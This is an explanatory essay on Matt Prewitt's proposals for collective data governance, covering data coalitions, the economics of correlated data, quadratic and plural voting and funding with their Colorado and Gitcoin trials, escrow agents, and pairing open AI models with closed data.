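# Matt Prewitt's proposals for democratic and collective governance of AI and its data

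## Matt Prewitt's case for governing data collectively

Matt Prewitt is a lawyer and writer who argues that the people whose information feeds digital services and AI systems should decide together how companies may use it. He wants the law to recognise member-controlled bodies, which he calls data coalitions, and to require technology companies to bargain with them. He developed the idea at the RadicalxChange Foundation, a US non-profit that experiments with new systems of voting, property and money. According to RadicalxChange's *Participatory governance for the age of AI*, the economist Glen Weyl founded the organisation in 2018, after he and the legal scholar Eric Posner wrote the book *Radical Markets*.

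Prewitt came to data policy from competition law. He studied economics at Brown University and law at the University of Michigan, and clerked for a federal court in New York, according to Sutter Health's *Matthew Prewitt*. He also represented plaintiffs in antitrust cases and consumer class actions, according to RadicalxChange's *Matt Prewitt*. A class action lets many people with the same complaint sue as one, an approach that clearly resembles his later proposals. He led the RadicalxChange foundation for years but no longer does. The foundation called him its former executive director when Jess Scully took the post, and Scully still held it in September 2026. *Toward Associational Data Rights*, an August policy brief by Cochrane, Prewitt and colleagues (2026), lists him as co-founder, though the foundation's own account names only Weyl as founder.

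### Presses, platforms and who owns the machines

Prewitt sets out his diagnosis most fully in *A View Of The Future Of Our Data*, an essay published in Noema magazine in 2021. He wrote it as a report from an imagined 2022 in which legislatures have already adopted his proposal, so his descriptions of how well coalitions work are forecasts and therefore poor evidence.

Prewitt starts with Gutenberg's printing press, which let a writer reach far more readers. Presses were expensive, though, and few writers owned one. A writer might rent a press for a small run, but if the text sold, bigger publishers reprinted it, saturated the market and kept the profit and the credit. After the Thirty Years' War ended in 1648, states answered the disorder of cheap print with harsh censorship, which the more progressive of them later rolled back. In 1710 the British Parliament passed the first copyright act,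 which Prewitt considers a success on the whole. He concludes that, as a general rule, new machines for processing information move power towards whoever owns the fastest ones, until the law gives the people who supply the information some way to push back.

Everyone who carries a phone now supplies data. Prewitt writes that before his imagined reform, the law protected intellectual property and personal records such as medical histories, but barely governed the traces people leave as they move, search and buy, which the industry calls data exhaust. Companies use those traces to predict and influence behaviour and to train algorithms that can imitate people's intellectual work. Prewitt would bring all of this data under collective control, even a pharmacy sensor's record that an unidentified person walked past on a Saturday afternoon.

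The history of copyright is an analogy that both supports and weakens Prewitt's case. He concedes that global media companies have since bent copyright to their own ends. Firms that deal in writing thus came to largely control a legal tool built for writers, and the same could happen to a data coalition. Erichsen and Prewitt (2020), in *Solving the Social Dilemma*, a post on RadicalxChange's site, admit that bargaining bodies are open to corruption and need close monitoring.

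Copyright gives an individual author a right against everyone else. Prewitt thinks a similar individual right would fail for data, and his 2020 post uses an inbox to show why. Thousands of messages in one person's inbox are also in other people's. If Ann has total control over her data, she can give those messages to a company, and the people who wrote to her then have no control over theirs. Few kinds of information avoid this problem. Even a genome, perhaps the most personal record there is, also describes parents and cousins. In the Noema essay, Prewitt compares individual data ownership to thousands of people owning different threads of one blanket.

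He is just as critical of open data, the policy of letting anyone use a dataset freely. He argues that the companies with the most computing power can make the best use of open data, so publishing it widens their lead. It is plausible that the richest firms gain the most, but his argument needs more support, because smaller users also gain something and he doesn't measure how the gains compare. Anyone can copy Wikipedia, for example, and Divya Siddarth, a researcher who worked with RadicalxChange, has pointed to it as a shared pool of knowledge that already works. Her example appears in *Radical Proposal* (2021), an article from Stanford HAI, the university's institute for AI research.

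The remaining alternative is detailed government rules, which Erichsen and Prewitt reject because people want such different things done with their data. Some would sell it, others would lock it away, and most have half-formed views that depend on context. A regulator would need "superhuman knowledge" to choose for all of them.

### What Ann's disclosure does to Ben

People share data literally, as in the inbox example. A subtler version of the problem arises when two people share no records but resemble each other. Data is relational in this sense when it reveals facts about many connected people, not only the person who discloses it.

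Suppose an insurer wants to estimate a trait of Ben's that has a correlation of 0.8 with the same trait in his sister Ann. Ben refuses to disclose his, but Ann discloses hers exactly. If the traits follow a bell curve, Ann's trait accounts for the square of the correlation, or 64%, of the variance in Ben's. Her disclosure therefore removes 64% of the insurer's uncertainty about Ben, measured as variance, and his refusal protects only the other 36%. The insurer's typical error falls by less, 40%, so a guess that used to miss by about 10 points now misses by about 6.

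The economic model of this effect comes from Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues (2022), in *Too Much Data*. They describe a platform that buys data from people whose traits correlate. Each person's data is a noisy reading of the trait, so less leaks than in the exact case. With a correlation of 0.8, traits with a variance of 1 and noise of the same size, Ann's data removes 32% of the variance about Ben. The effect on prices is severe all the same. A person will sell for whatever makes up for the *additional* loss of privacy, and for traits of this size their formula reduces to:

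price = v × (1 − L)² / (2 − L)

Here v is how much the person values privacy, on a scale where the same information is worth 1 to the platform, and L is the share of the variance that other people's data has already removed. If nobody else has sold, L is zero and the platform must pay 0.5v. Once Ann has sold, L is 0.32 and Ben will accept about 0.275v. Ann will accept the same price if Ben is selling, so the platform can buy both people's data for about 0.275v each. When the correlation rises above roughly 0.85, the platform pays less in total for two people's data than it would for one person's.

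So people sell data they would rather have kept. When the correlation between two people's data is 0.8, the platform still buys from both if each values privacy at up to about 2.16 times what the information is worth to the platform. Every such sale destroys value overall if they value their privacy more than the platform values the information.

By the same formulas, Ann and Ben together lose privacy worth about 1.19v when both sets of data are sold, but a platform that deals with them separately pays about 0.55v in total. The platform gains 1.19 from the purchase, so if Ann and Ben bargained jointly, they would agree to sell only when v is below 1, which is exactly when the sale does more good than harm. This example illustrates the case for a data coalition, but it depends on Ann and Ben joining the same one. If Ann joins a coalition that seeks revenue and Ben joins one that guards privacy,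 Ann's coalition will still reveal information about Ben when it sells her data, as Ann did when she sold it herself.

The problem does not require a correlation as high as 0.8, which is high for two people picked from a crowd. In another example, Acemoglu and colleagues take two groups of ten people, with correlations of only 0.05 inside each group. One group values its privacy slightly less than the platform values the data, and the other values its privacy more. If the second group values its privacy highly enough, fairly small correlations between the groups are enough for the data market to do net harm. Competition between platforms does not solve this and can make it worse. The market works well only when the data of the people who care most about privacy is not correlated with the data of anyone who is selling.

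Their own remedy, however, is an intermediary that transforms each person's data to remove what it reveals about others, not a bargaining body. They also consider taxes on data transactions. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) starts from the same correlation problem and recommends limits on inference, such as a ban on using data for certain predictions. The economics gives Prewitt a strong argument against leaving everything to individual sales, but not for choosing coalitions over other remedies.

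The spillover can also be beneficial. In *Data Coalitions & Escrow Agents*, Henderson and Prewitt (2023) consider someone who sends a DNA sample to the testing company 23andMe. The customer benefits by learning about their ancestry, but relatives who wanted to keep that ancestry private lose out. Medical researchers may use the data to improve diagnosis for strangers, and insurers may use it to turn down people with similar genes. Whether the transaction seems good or bad overall can change as more of the affected people are considered. In the Noema essay, Prewitt adds that withholding data can harm others too, as when someone refuses to take part in contact tracing during an epidemic.

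A newer model of this two-sidedness poses some trouble for Prewitt's argument. Sun (2026), in *The Privacy Externality of Disclosing Correlated Data*, studies a firm that passes on information about one customer, which leads a second seller to charge some similar customers more and others less. Sun finds that letting each customer veto the use of another person's record in setting their own price works better than either a ban or no restrictions. This individual right works in the model without any coalition, but it differs from the data ownership that Prewitt attacks. It gives customers control over what a seller may do to them with data, rather than control over the data itself, even their own. Sun's result covers only pricing and has little bearing on harms such as surveillance, where a person may never learn that anyone made an inference. Still, it weakens the claim that individual rights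 must fail wherever data is relational.

Law professor Salomé Viljoen developed the legal theory behind relational data. Viljoen (2021), in *A Relational Theory of Data Governance*, argues that companies collect data mainly to learn how groups of people resemble one another, then apply what they learn to anyone who shares the relevant features, including people who never gave them any data. Privacy law covers the exchange between one person and one company, so it doesn't account for the interests of everyone else in the group. Viljoen faults two popular reforms, stronger individual control over data and payment to individuals for it, for the same reason. Beyond price and consent, Viljoen considers data practices unjust when they create or deepen inequality between groups, and proposes as a remedy democratic institutions that can weigh one group's interests against another's.

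By August 2021, Prewitt, Weyl, Viljoen and Daron Acemoglu had all signed RadicalxChange's *A Letter on Data Governance and Democracy* (2021), which describes most data as a shared resource that needs responsible governance and calls for independent, democratically accountable intermediaries. The signatories said they might differ on specifics.

### The data coalition

By then RadicalxChange had drafted the Data Freedom Act, an outline for legislators. Erichsen and Prewitt date the first sketch to 2019, and Henderson and Prewitt date the Act's release to 2020. Stanford HAI credits the initial draft to Prewitt, Weyl and others. The Act's central proposal was collective bargaining, in which a company that wanted people's data would have to negotiate with representatives those people controlled.

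Prewitt's Noema essay describes how these coalitions might work for their members. People join one whose priorities they share, which might be privacy, medical research or revenue for members. They vote on policy, either directly or through delegates. (Henderson and Prewitt later suggest plural voting, RadicalxChange's name for a family of voting rules that let people express how strongly they feel.) Anyone who dislikes the result can leave for a different coalition. Prewitt compares the coalitions to credit unions and old-fashioned mutual insurers, and expects some to have millions of members.

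Each coalition would owe its members fiduciary duties, which are legal duties to act with care and loyalty in their interest, as a trustee must for the beneficiaries of a trust. For example, a coalition could not accept a favour from a platform in return for lenient terms.

But a coalition owes this duty to its members, and Prewitt's whole case rests on the harm that data deals do to people outside them. Loyalty to its members gives a coalition no reason to protect anyone else. Henderson and Prewitt recognize that coalitions would harm one another just as individuals do now, and so would need to be accountable to one another. They say the Act provided for mediation, auditing, and sharing profits between coalitions. That brings back a public authority that has to weigh one group's claims against another's, which is close to what Erichsen and Prewitt thought no regulator could do. The authority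 may need to know less to settle disputes than to write rules, but it would still have to make the hardest judgments, and it isn't clear how it should make them.

Prewitt does not expect coalitions to grow up unaided, and he names three things that lawmakers would have to do.

- **Make coalitions unavoidable.** Companies must have to deal with them. Otherwise the companies will go round them and buy from whichever individuals sell most cheaply, as the platform does with Ann.
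- **Regulate coalitions specially.** Rules must keep them independent of the businesses they bargain with and faithful to their members, and must simplify disputes between coalitions whose data overlaps.
- **Let people delegate their data rights.** Europe's General Data Protection Regulation and California's Consumer Privacy Act give rights to individuals. A coalition can bargain only if members can lend it those rights for a time. Prewitt likens a ban on delegation to American "right to work" laws, which stop unions from requiring the workers they represent to pay fees and which, he says, neuter the unions.

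The bargaining threat is a strike. If a coalition cannot agree terms with Slack, the workplace messaging service, its members cannot use Slack.

### Whose choice, and who pays for a strike

One objection is that coalitions override individual choice, since a member may be happy to share everything while the coalition votes to share nothing. Prewitt answers that disclosure was never a private matter. Because it helps or harms other people, a decision about data should be more like a vote, which a citizen casts with some responsibility to others, than a decision about one's own money. He adds that people have less choice now than it seems. Keeping one's messages away from Gmail made little sense once most of one's correspondents were using it. A member who loses a vote can also leave the coalition.

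The point about Gmail is good. The right to leave is less reassuring because it works against the rest of the argument. If unhappy members can move to a coalition with laxer terms, companies can court the laxest one, and its members' data will expose everybody who resembles them. Prewitt also leaves open what happens to people who join no coalition. In the essay, companies must negotiate over data about anyone who has joined. If outsiders may still deal with companies directly, some will again sell their data cheaply. Otherwise, membership is close to compulsory, which makes the complaint about individual choice much stronger.

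A strike may deprive members of a service they need, and Prewitt acknowledges that "a lot of people fretted about this at first". He replies that the threat of a strike would usually be enough. Companies would offer better terms to avoid one, rivals would pick up the users of any company that refused, and services would have to work with one another instead of locking people in. This scenario is set in his imagined 2022, so it is a prediction about bargaining that has no evidence behind it yet. An employee whose firm runs on Slack also can't simply switch to another service, whatever the coalition decides.

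Correlation between people's data also weakens Prewitt's case for strikes. A company loses little when a small coalition withholds data that the company can largely infer from everyone else. If Ben strikes alone, he withholds at most 36% of the variance in his own trait. A coalition gains real leverage from withholding data only when it includes most of the people who resemble its members. But a strike also takes away customers, which may hurt a service that depends on advertising or subscriptions more than losing their data does. This is probably why Prewitt ties the strike to the loss of the whole service. It also means that the pressure comes from the members' inconvenience, so he cannot design a strike that avoids it.

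### Paying for what nobody owns

Prewitt's most quoted line is that data "cannot be owned, but must be governed". RadicalxChange's *The Data Freedom Act*, a later summary of the proposal, is hard to reconcile with that line. It describes data as a form of digital labour and says the Act would give ordinary people a new source of income by paying them for what they contribute. The idea of data as labour goes back to Weyl's circle and to the technologist Jaron Lanier, whose 2013 book *Who Owns the Future?* Henderson and Prewitt treat as the start of the movement. The 2020 post combines elements of both positions. Erichsen and Prewitt say that individual control of data is impossible, but their list of good examples includes the Data Dividend Project, whose main aim was to establish property rights in data. They add that not every project on the list matched their vision.

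The positions are partly compatible. Workers draw wages without owning a factory's output, and a coalition could license the use of a dataset and let members vote on how to spend the proceeds. Paying individuals is harder, because to pay Ann for her data, a coalition has to decide how much of its value came from Ann and how much from Ben, whom the data also describes. The coalition can't rely on market prices to decide this, because the correlation between Ann's data and Ben's drove those prices down.

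Payment could also work against the coalition's other purposes. *Data Unions*, a note in the California Law Review, warns that people who are paid for data may hand over more of it, and argues that data unions should exist to correct an imbalance of power, not to earn revenue. Prewitt's position allows for that view, since members of his coalitions could vote for privacy over income. But that vote will be harder for poor members than for rich ones, and it is the poor to whom RadicalxChange promises a new source of income in its summary. Cochrane and colleagues keep both aims in the 2026 brief. They call data "co-produced" rather than owned, and list fair value among its producers' interests, alongside privacy and control.

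## Quadratic and plural rules for voting and funding

A coalition with millions of members needs a way to turn their views into a policy. In an ordinary vote, a member who would barely notice a data deal counts for as much as one whose livelihood depends on it. RadicalxChange promotes rules that also measure how much people care. Prewitt has publicly argued for these rules but did not invent them. Glen Weyl proposed quadratic voting in 2012, and he and Steven Lalley later proved that under standard economic assumptions it leads large groups to nearly optimal decisions. *A Flexible Design for Funding Public Goods* (Buterin, Hitzig and Weyl, 2018) recounts that history and extends the idea from voting to funding.

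### The price of a vote

Quadratic voting gives everyone the same budget of credits and charges v² credits for v votes on an issue. One vote costs 1 credit, two cost 4 and three cost 9. With 100 credits, a voter can cast ten votes on one issue, five on each of four, or one on each of a hundred.

Under the quadratic rule, each further vote on an issue takes more credits than the last, so a sensible voter stops when the next vote is no longer worth the credits. Votes are then proportional to how much the voter cares. A member who cares three times as much about privacy as about revenue, and has 10 credits, would cast three votes on privacy for 9 credits and one on revenue for 1. If every vote took one credit, anyone who cared slightly more about one issue than the rest would have reason to spend everything on it.

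A minority can win under quadratic voting if its members care more. Suppose 70 members of a coalition mildly favour selling location data and spend 9 credits each for 3 votes, while 30 members strongly object and spend 100 credits each for 10 votes. The sale fails by 300 votes to 210. Prewitt defended this in an interview with The Colorado Sun (2019), saying that a minority facing oppression ought to be able to speak loudly. He also said that the rule "imposes a cost on fanaticism", since the 30 objectors have no credits left to spend on other questions. He called quadratic voting an incremental improvement on one person, one vote, and thought popular elections might use it one day.

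Weyl's original version had people pay for votes with money, which favours the rich. Equal credit budgets remove that advantage, but the votes then show only which issues each person cares about most. Someone who cares deeply about every issue gets the same 100 credits as someone who hardly cares about any.

### Colorado's spending bills

The best-known trial took place in the Colorado legislature. In spring 2019, more than 100 bills that would together cost over $120 million were competing for about $40 million. The year before, House Democrats had given each member 15 votes to cast for 15 bills. Chris Hansen, who chaired the House Appropriations Committee, said this produced a "big blob" of bills with roughly equal support. In 2019 the Democrats switched to quadratic voting and voted anonymously by computer. A bill on the gender pay gap came first, and health care bills took five of the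 top ten places.

Hansen told the Sun that the new method gave a clearer signal, but that Democrats would undoubtedly have funded many of the same bills without it. Senate Democrats ranked their favourite bills instead, and their appropriations chair thought this was a simpler way to reach a similar outcome. The two chambers' lists are hard to compare because House members mostly backed House bills and may not have known the Senate bills.

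Some major bills, including one on legalising sports betting, got few votes. Hansen believed his colleagues saw no point in spending credits on bills that were sure to get money. If so, a low score could mean either that members didn't care about a bill or that they were confident it would be funded, and leaders had to judge which. They funded some low-ranked bills.

According to RadicalxChange's *Quadratic Voting in Colorado*, Democrats in both chambers of the state legislature used quadratic voting in 2021 to vote on more than 80 bills competing for $50 million, and Senate Republicans joined in 2022. A state taskforce also used it to compare 19 proposals on behavioural health and found strong support for a new agency, which the governor endorsed.

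RadicalxChange had run the polls by emailing each legislator a voting link, adding up the votes and destroying the individual ballots. The Denver District Court's *Order re: Determination of Questions of Law* (2024) held that this process counted as a meeting under Colorado's open meetings law, even though each legislator voted alone. The judge did not object to quadratic voting itself. Legislators could keep using it if they made their votes public, The Colorado Sun reported. Democrats instead adopted a different process that April, as Goodland reported in *The votes are in and here’s what Colorado lawmakers want to spend money on*.

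This is awkward for quadratic voting, which benefits from secrecy. Hansen credited secrecy with reducing political pressure on members, and RadicalxChange's *Plural Voting* recommends privacy as a defence against vote buying, since a buyer who can't see the ballot can't check how the person voted. A data coalition could let ordinary members vote in secret, but its delegates are more like legislators, and members would need to see how they voted. That information would also help any company hoping to influence the delegates.

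Colorado's use of quadratic voting had no control group, and the controlled evidence comes mostly from surveys. In an ordinary survey, people can "strongly agree" with everything. RadicalxChange's *Quadratic Voting* argues that this encourages respondents to "shout", and that a fixed budget makes them choose. Miller, Weyl and Kanich (2025), in *Fair Decisions through Plurality*, cite studies, including one from 2017 by David Quarfoot and colleagues, as showing that surveys with quadratic-style rules capture people's preferences more accurately. This is encouraging, but survey respondents have little reason to bluff or trade votes, and people may have more reason to when money depends on the result.

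### What Facebook's users could not propose

In 2009, after a controversy over its use of personal data, Facebook began letting users vote on its data policies. It dropped the votes in 2012 because few people took part. In their 2026 brief, Cochrane and colleagues argue that the scheme failed because users could only accept or reject options that Facebook had written. A better method of counting votes would not have solved that problem. Users also knew far less than the company about what the choices meant. The brief adds that very few people in 2011 could have foreseen that their data would go into generative AI.

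This is plausible, but the brief offers no evidence that more people would have voted if they could have written the options. It also says that people have limited time and focus on what is familiar, which alone might explain the low turnout. A coalition's members would be just as busy, and quadratic voting takes more effort than a yes-or-no vote. On Facebook's ballot, quadratic voting would only have measured how strongly users felt about the company's own proposals.

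Buterin and colleagues acknowledge that quadratic voting takes the list of decisions as given and that somebody has to draw it up. They designed their funding rule so that anyone could propose a project.

### Matching small gifts

Quadratic funding tells a sponsor, such as a government or a foundation, how to top up people's donations to projects that benefit many. If the donors to a project give c₁, c₂ and so on, the project receives:

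total funding = (√c₁ + √c₂ + … + √cₙ)²

Under quadratic funding, a project that gets $1 from each of a hundred people receives $10,000 in total, of which the sponsor pays $9,900, while a project that gets $100 from one person receives nothing from the sponsor.

The rule is meant to overcome free riding. People give too little to things that everyone can use, such as open-source software, because each donor weighs the full cost of a gift against only their own share of the benefit. Under the rule, if a hundred donors give $1 each, one more cent from any of them raises the project's funding by about a dollar, so each donor bears a hundredth of the cost of extra funding. With unequal gifts the donors' shares differ, but they always add up to one. If everyone gives until their own benefit from another dollar of funding equals their share of its cost, then their combined benefit from that dollar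 is exactly one dollar. Funding is then at the right level, because any further dollar would cost more than it was worth.

The proof assumes that donors are selfish, that the organisers can tell one person from another, and that the sponsor will pay the full amount the formula produces. The last assumption does not hold for Gitcoin, a crowdfunding platform that adopted the rule soon after its invention. Its funding rounds usually have a fixed pool of $50,000 to $200,000, and it scales the matches to fit, so a larger match for one project leaves less for the others.

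### Fake accounts and real friends

Both rules reward anyone who can spread a sum over several accounts. A single account with 100 credits can cast ten votes on an issue. If the same credits are split evenly among four accounts, each can cast five votes, for a total of 20. In quadratic funding, a cheat who splits $100 among a hundred fake donors raises a project's total from $100 to $10,000.

Real people can do this without fake accounts, so checking identities would not catch them. Suppose four members each care about a different issue. Acting alone, each spends 100 credits and gives their own issue ten votes. If they agree to each put 25 credits on every issue, each issue gets 20 votes.

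People can distort quadratic funding without planning to. In *Designing Pluralistic Mechanisms for Quadratic Funding*, Miller, Weyl and Erichsen (2023) point out that the formula treats a conspiracy the same way as natural agreement among people who know each other. Miller and colleagues prove in their 2025 paper that quadratic funding provides too much money as soon as one person gives partly for another's sake. In their example, one project benefits two people and a second benefits only one, who has many friends. The friends donate to the second project out of affection, and as their number grows, its share of the funding pool approaches 100%.

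Miller and colleagues interviewed eight volunteers who managed funding rounds at Gitcoin, and six complained that quadratic funding gave too much to the most popular projects. One said donors picked projects they already knew instead of judging which deserved the money.

### Discounting agreement among connected people

Weyl and his co-authors responded with a plural version that gives less weight to agreement among people with social ties. Their funding rule sorts donors into groups. For each pair of groups, it adds up the gifts from people who belong only to the first, does the same for the second, multiplies the two sums and takes the square root. The project's match is the sum of these square roots over all pairs, counting each pair in both orders. They extend the rule to voting by taking the square root of the project's total funding, which is the match plus the gifts. RadicalxChange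 now also uses "plural voting" for plain quadratic voting, including Colorado's.

Applied to the four accounts above, with $25 or 25 credits in each, the formulas give:

| How the rule groups the accounts | Match | Votes |
|---|---|---|
| Four separate groups | $300 | 20 |
| Two groups of two | $100 | About 14 |
| One group | $0 | 10 |

Splitting the credits gains nothing if the rule treats all four accounts as one group, but it works as well as before if the rule treats them as strangers. The rule therefore depends on knowing who is connected to whom, and on *proof of personhood*, some way to show that each account belongs to a different human being. For this proof, RadicalxChange suggests anything from an email check to government ID.

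Gitcoin had trouble finding the social data. It first looked at public blockchain records of events and memberships, but only about 20% of donors had any. It then grouped donors by the exact set of projects they supported. It dropped that method because colluders could disguise themselves by each giving small sums to different extra projects. It finally treated each project's donors as a group. One manager pointed out that under this method, people who independently conclude that the same projects are good look connected, so the rule discounts their support.

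A data coalition would face a harder version of the problem. To apply the discount, it would have to record its members' families, friendships and workplaces, the kind of relational data that many may have joined to protect. The discount would also reduce the influence of groups that agree for good reasons. Nurses from one hospital who all oppose the sale of staff records would count for less than the same number of unconnected members, even though the nurses know more about the matter.

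### Results from the funding rounds

Gitcoin introduced the plural rule in late 2023 and let managers choose between it, the original rule and a blend of the two. Miller and colleagues report that 32 of the next 38 rounds used the plural rule or a blend, and that these rounds distributed about $4 million of the roughly $4.5 million total. All eight managers they interviewed thought the new rule distributed money better. Half worried that it would discourage participation, because a donation no longer guaranteed a larger match and advertising helped less.

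The paper also simulates 25 donors in five groups who give to a single project, with no limit on the matching money. The plural rule did at least as well as quadratic funding in the cases tested, and still performed well when group membership poorly predicted which donors cared about each other. Real funding rounds, however, have many projects and a fixed pool of matching money. The interviews and adoption figures show that managers liked the rule, but nobody has yet shown that the projects it favoured did more good. One of the inventors worked part-time for Gitcoin during the research. Summer of Protocols' *Plurality in Practice* also finds plural methods promising but notes that they have had little experimental testing.

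Quadratic funding remains in use. *TwoStepDemocracy* (2026), a design for running decentralised software projects, calls it a prominent way to fund shared work. In September 2026, RadicalxChange said that Gitcoin's grants had distributed more than $60 million.

### The connection to AI

Prewitt himself links these rules to AI only indirectly. His 2019 remarks concerned legislatures and elections. In their 2023 report, Henderson and Prewitt argue that companies should have to deal with data coalitions to get the best recent data for training AI. They suggest in a footnote that plural voting could help coalitions find consensus internally, but they expect it to help less between coalitions, whose interests will conflict. This seems right, because a joint vote needs prior agreement on who may vote and how many credits each side gets, and rival coalitions would have strong reasons to fight over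 both.

The direct link between these rules and AI governance comes from Weyl and from RadicalxChange as an organisation. In *A Case Study in Plural Governance Design*, Miller, Kanich and Weyl (2024) present the plural funding rule as a framework for public decisions in general, including those about AI alignment (making AI systems act on human values). In July 2026, RadicalxChange and three partner organisations held an online side event at the first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a forum for governments and others to discuss AI rules. RadicalxChange's announcement lists Weyl and Jess Scully among the five speakers, but not Prewitt.

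The event asked what AI governance would need to do for everyone present to feel "seen by AI". RadicalxChange's *Can AI See Me?* (2026) reports that 39 participants voted on 84 statements using Pol.is, an online tool that groups people by how they vote and shows where the groups agree. Some participants then condensed the results into ten principles, and 17 people ranked these by quadratic vote with 99 credits each. Privacy and a ban on manipulation tied for first with 62 votes each, and AI's place in faith came last with 15.

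The order of the other principles means little. Nine of the ten received between 41 and 62 votes, so one or two voters could have rearranged much of the list. For comparison, each principle would have received 51 votes if all 17 voters had put three votes on every principle, which each could have done for 90 credits.

Participants could write their own statements, which Facebook's users could not, but the organisers supplied many of the statements, including the one RadicalxChange features most prominently, that communities need a real way to challenge how AI represents their tradition. Of the 33 people who voted on that statement, 32 agreed with it. The conveners sent the ten principles and the voting record to the Dialogue's secretariat ten days later. Like the Colorado polls, the vote was not binding.

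## Data coalitions without a new law, 2023 to 2026

In June 2023, three years after the Data Freedom Act came out, Henderson and Prewitt admitted in a report that data coalitions had "struggled to gain momentum" without policy support. They did not expect a law soon, because it would run against powerful interests, so they asked how far coalitions could get with software and private institutions. They hoped to build some large enough for governments to notice.

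The EU went part of the way with its Data Governance Act, which took effect in September 2023. The Act sets rules for data intermediaries, bodies that stand between people and the companies that use their data. Henderson and Prewitt complained that it treats these bodies as marketplaces rather than fiduciaries and keeps the old idea of individual control. Their criticism is a little harsh. As Duncan explains in *Data protection beyond data rights* (2023), the Act does aim to strengthen individuals' control, but it also lets intermediaries negotiate terms for a group. The larger gap, from Prewitt's point of view, is that no company has to negotiate with them.

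### Proofs, locked data and rented access

The first risk to a data coalition is that its own members will leak its data. Anyone who can read a file can copy it, and no software can stop someone from photographing a screen. Henderson and Prewitt propose making leaked information hard to believe by using a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else.

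Suppose the coalition wants to prove a fact, X, to a member named Alice. It sends her a proof of the statement "Either X is true, or I am Alice." Alice knows that she did not make the proof, so X must be true. If she forwards it to Bob, it doesn't show him that X is true, because Alice could have made the proof herself even if X were false. To convince Bob, the coalition has to issue a new proof with his name in it.

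Henderson and Prewitt acknowledge that the method works only if outsiders cannot check the fact for themselves. That rules out much of what AI developers want, because a developer can read a leaked article, or train a small model on a leaked dataset and see whether the model improves.

Outsiders may also have good reasons to use the data. In the report's example, Charlie wants to train a model on it. He sends the model to a machine that the coalition controls, and encryption lets the model run approved calculations on data that he never sees. The raw data stays on that machine, but the results leave it, and enough results can expose the data. If a coalition reveals that its ten members earn $50,000 on average, and that nine of them earn $48,000 on average, anyone can work out that the tenth earns $68,000.

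*Differential privacy* guards against this by adding random noise to each answer. With noise of about $1,000, the averages are still useful, but the estimate of the tenth salary is typically off by about $13,000. Someone could average out the noise by repeating questions, so the coalition also has to limit how many it answers. The approach suits statistics better than generative AI, because a developer who trains a model wants to take it away from the coalition, including whatever it has learned from the data.

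A coalition could choose who gets access by auctioning licences under *partial common ownership*. Each licence holder names a price, pays a regular fee based on it, and must sell to any eligible buyer who offers that price. With a yearly fee of 10%, Charlie might name $50,000 and pay $5,000 a year. If he named $20,000, he would pay only $2,000 a year, but a rival who valued the licence at $30,000 could buy it for $20,000. According to RadicalxChange's 2026 essay *Two Radical Ways to Share AI Ownership*, Taiwan ran a system like this for land from 1954 to 1977, with the state as the only possible buyer.

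The essay also raises the good objection that the highest bidder for land will usually put it to productive use, while the highest bidder for an AI system may just be whoever can extract the most money from it. The same applies to data. Henderson and Prewitt partly avoid this problem by letting the coalition decide who may bid and for what uses. But they don't address the fact that Charlie keeps the model he trained when a rival takes over his licence, whereas a seller of land loses the use of it.

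### The escrow agent

Software can enforce a coalition's rules, but somebody still has to judge whether a particular answer should go to a particular person. Henderson and Prewitt give this job to an escrow agent, a neutral third party that sees both the coalition's data and the user's question.

In their example, Charlie is in Chicago for the weekend and asks where to go on Saturday night. His model has the information that he loves sugary soda, which he wants to keep private. A coalition has good data on the city's restaurants but wants it used only to support healthy eating. The best match for Charlie is a place called Sweet Tooth.

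Charlie can't tell whether the answer is worth having until he sees it, and by then the coalition can no longer withhold it. The coalition wants to know that the answer fits its mission, but seeing it next to Charlie's question might reveal his taste for sugar. So the agent runs the query in a sealed computing environment and judges the answer for both of them.

The agent's decision depends partly on what the coalition is entitled to know. The agent may refuse, to protect Charlie, if the coalition must learn who asked, what they asked and what the answer was. It may go ahead if the coalition learns only Charlie's name and the answer, since one trip to Sweet Tooth reveals little about him. A long list of such places would reveal much more, so the agent also has to keep track of how many it has disclosed.

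This protects Charlie better than it protects the coalition. Its members wanted their data to promote healthy eating, and sending Charlie to Sweet Tooth defeats that purpose even if they never learn what he asked. Refusing to answer can also leak information, because if Charlie knows the coalition's mission, he can guess that the best answer was something unhealthy.

To hold agents to account, Henderson and Prewitt propose that each one keep a tamper-proof log of every request, permission and answer. Regulators or other agents could audit the log to check that the agent had stayed within its authority. These auditors might see only proofs about the log's contents, so that the audit didn't reveal the secrets it was meant to protect. Henderson and Prewitt borrow the philosopher Dorota Mokrosinska's distinction between secrets that people know exist, and can therefore challenge, and secrets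 whose existence is hidden.

Agents could also inspect AI models, if developers allowed it. They would examine a model's training data and inner workings and judge whether it fitted the public's values. They would also measure how much each coalition's data had improved the model, so that the coalition was paid fairly, and could refuse data to a poorly documented model. Henderson and Prewitt can only hope that developers will grant this access. Even a willing developer could not fully explain its model, because researchers still understand only part of how large models work.

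An agent with all these duties would itself concentrate power. It would know the secrets of many coalitions and companies, and Henderson and Prewitt would also let it arbitrate between coalitions. They accept that agents "could become quite powerful". Their safeguards include appeals, independence from anyone who holds or uses data, and a network of agents instead of just one.

These safeguards would work better against corruption than against bad judgement. A log can show that an agent opened a file without permission, but not whether it gave Charlie's privacy the right weight. Charlie would also struggle to appeal against a refusal without knowing what the agent had withheld. If there are many agents, powerful companies can seek out the most lenient, so Henderson and Prewitt want common rules for them all. Enforcing those rules again suggests a need for a public authority. Although a monopoly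 platform would be an odd choice of regulator, they suggest that one could regulate the coalitions inside its own service until states step in.

### Open models and closed data

In early 2025 Prewitt put more weight on producing new data than on protecting existing data. In *Three Pathways to Distributed Power in the AI Economy* (2025), he considers three ways to stop AI from concentrating power and concludes that none is enough alone.

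- **Open models**, which anyone can download and run, spread power only while they stay close to the best proprietary ones. Prewitt fears that they will fall behind as general training data runs short and computing power counts for more. He also mentions the safety risks of releasing them.
- **State power** has a different weakness in each kind of country. A state without leading models has little hold over their owners. In a state that has them, the owners may grow rich enough to control politics, or the government may control the models and stop answering to its citizens.
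- **Collective bargaining** cannot match the money that buys computing power. Prewitt also concedes that specialised data is unlikely to be critical to the best general models.

He therefore proposes to combine open models with closed data. A group that holds a unique dataset could use it to train an open model, which might rival the leading general models in that one field. Bodies that RadicalxChange now calls trusted data intermediaries would manage these datasets and bargain over them on the group's behalf, with some of the leverage of a union.

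Prewitt illustrates this with a thought experiment. The public hospitals of a medium-sized country place all their medical data under one intermediary, which answers to all citizens. No developer has ever had such detailed records. The intermediary protects patients' interests and uses the data to build a leading medical AI with technology that is advanced but not the best. The model leads to medical breakthroughs, and the citizens share in the income from selling it abroad.

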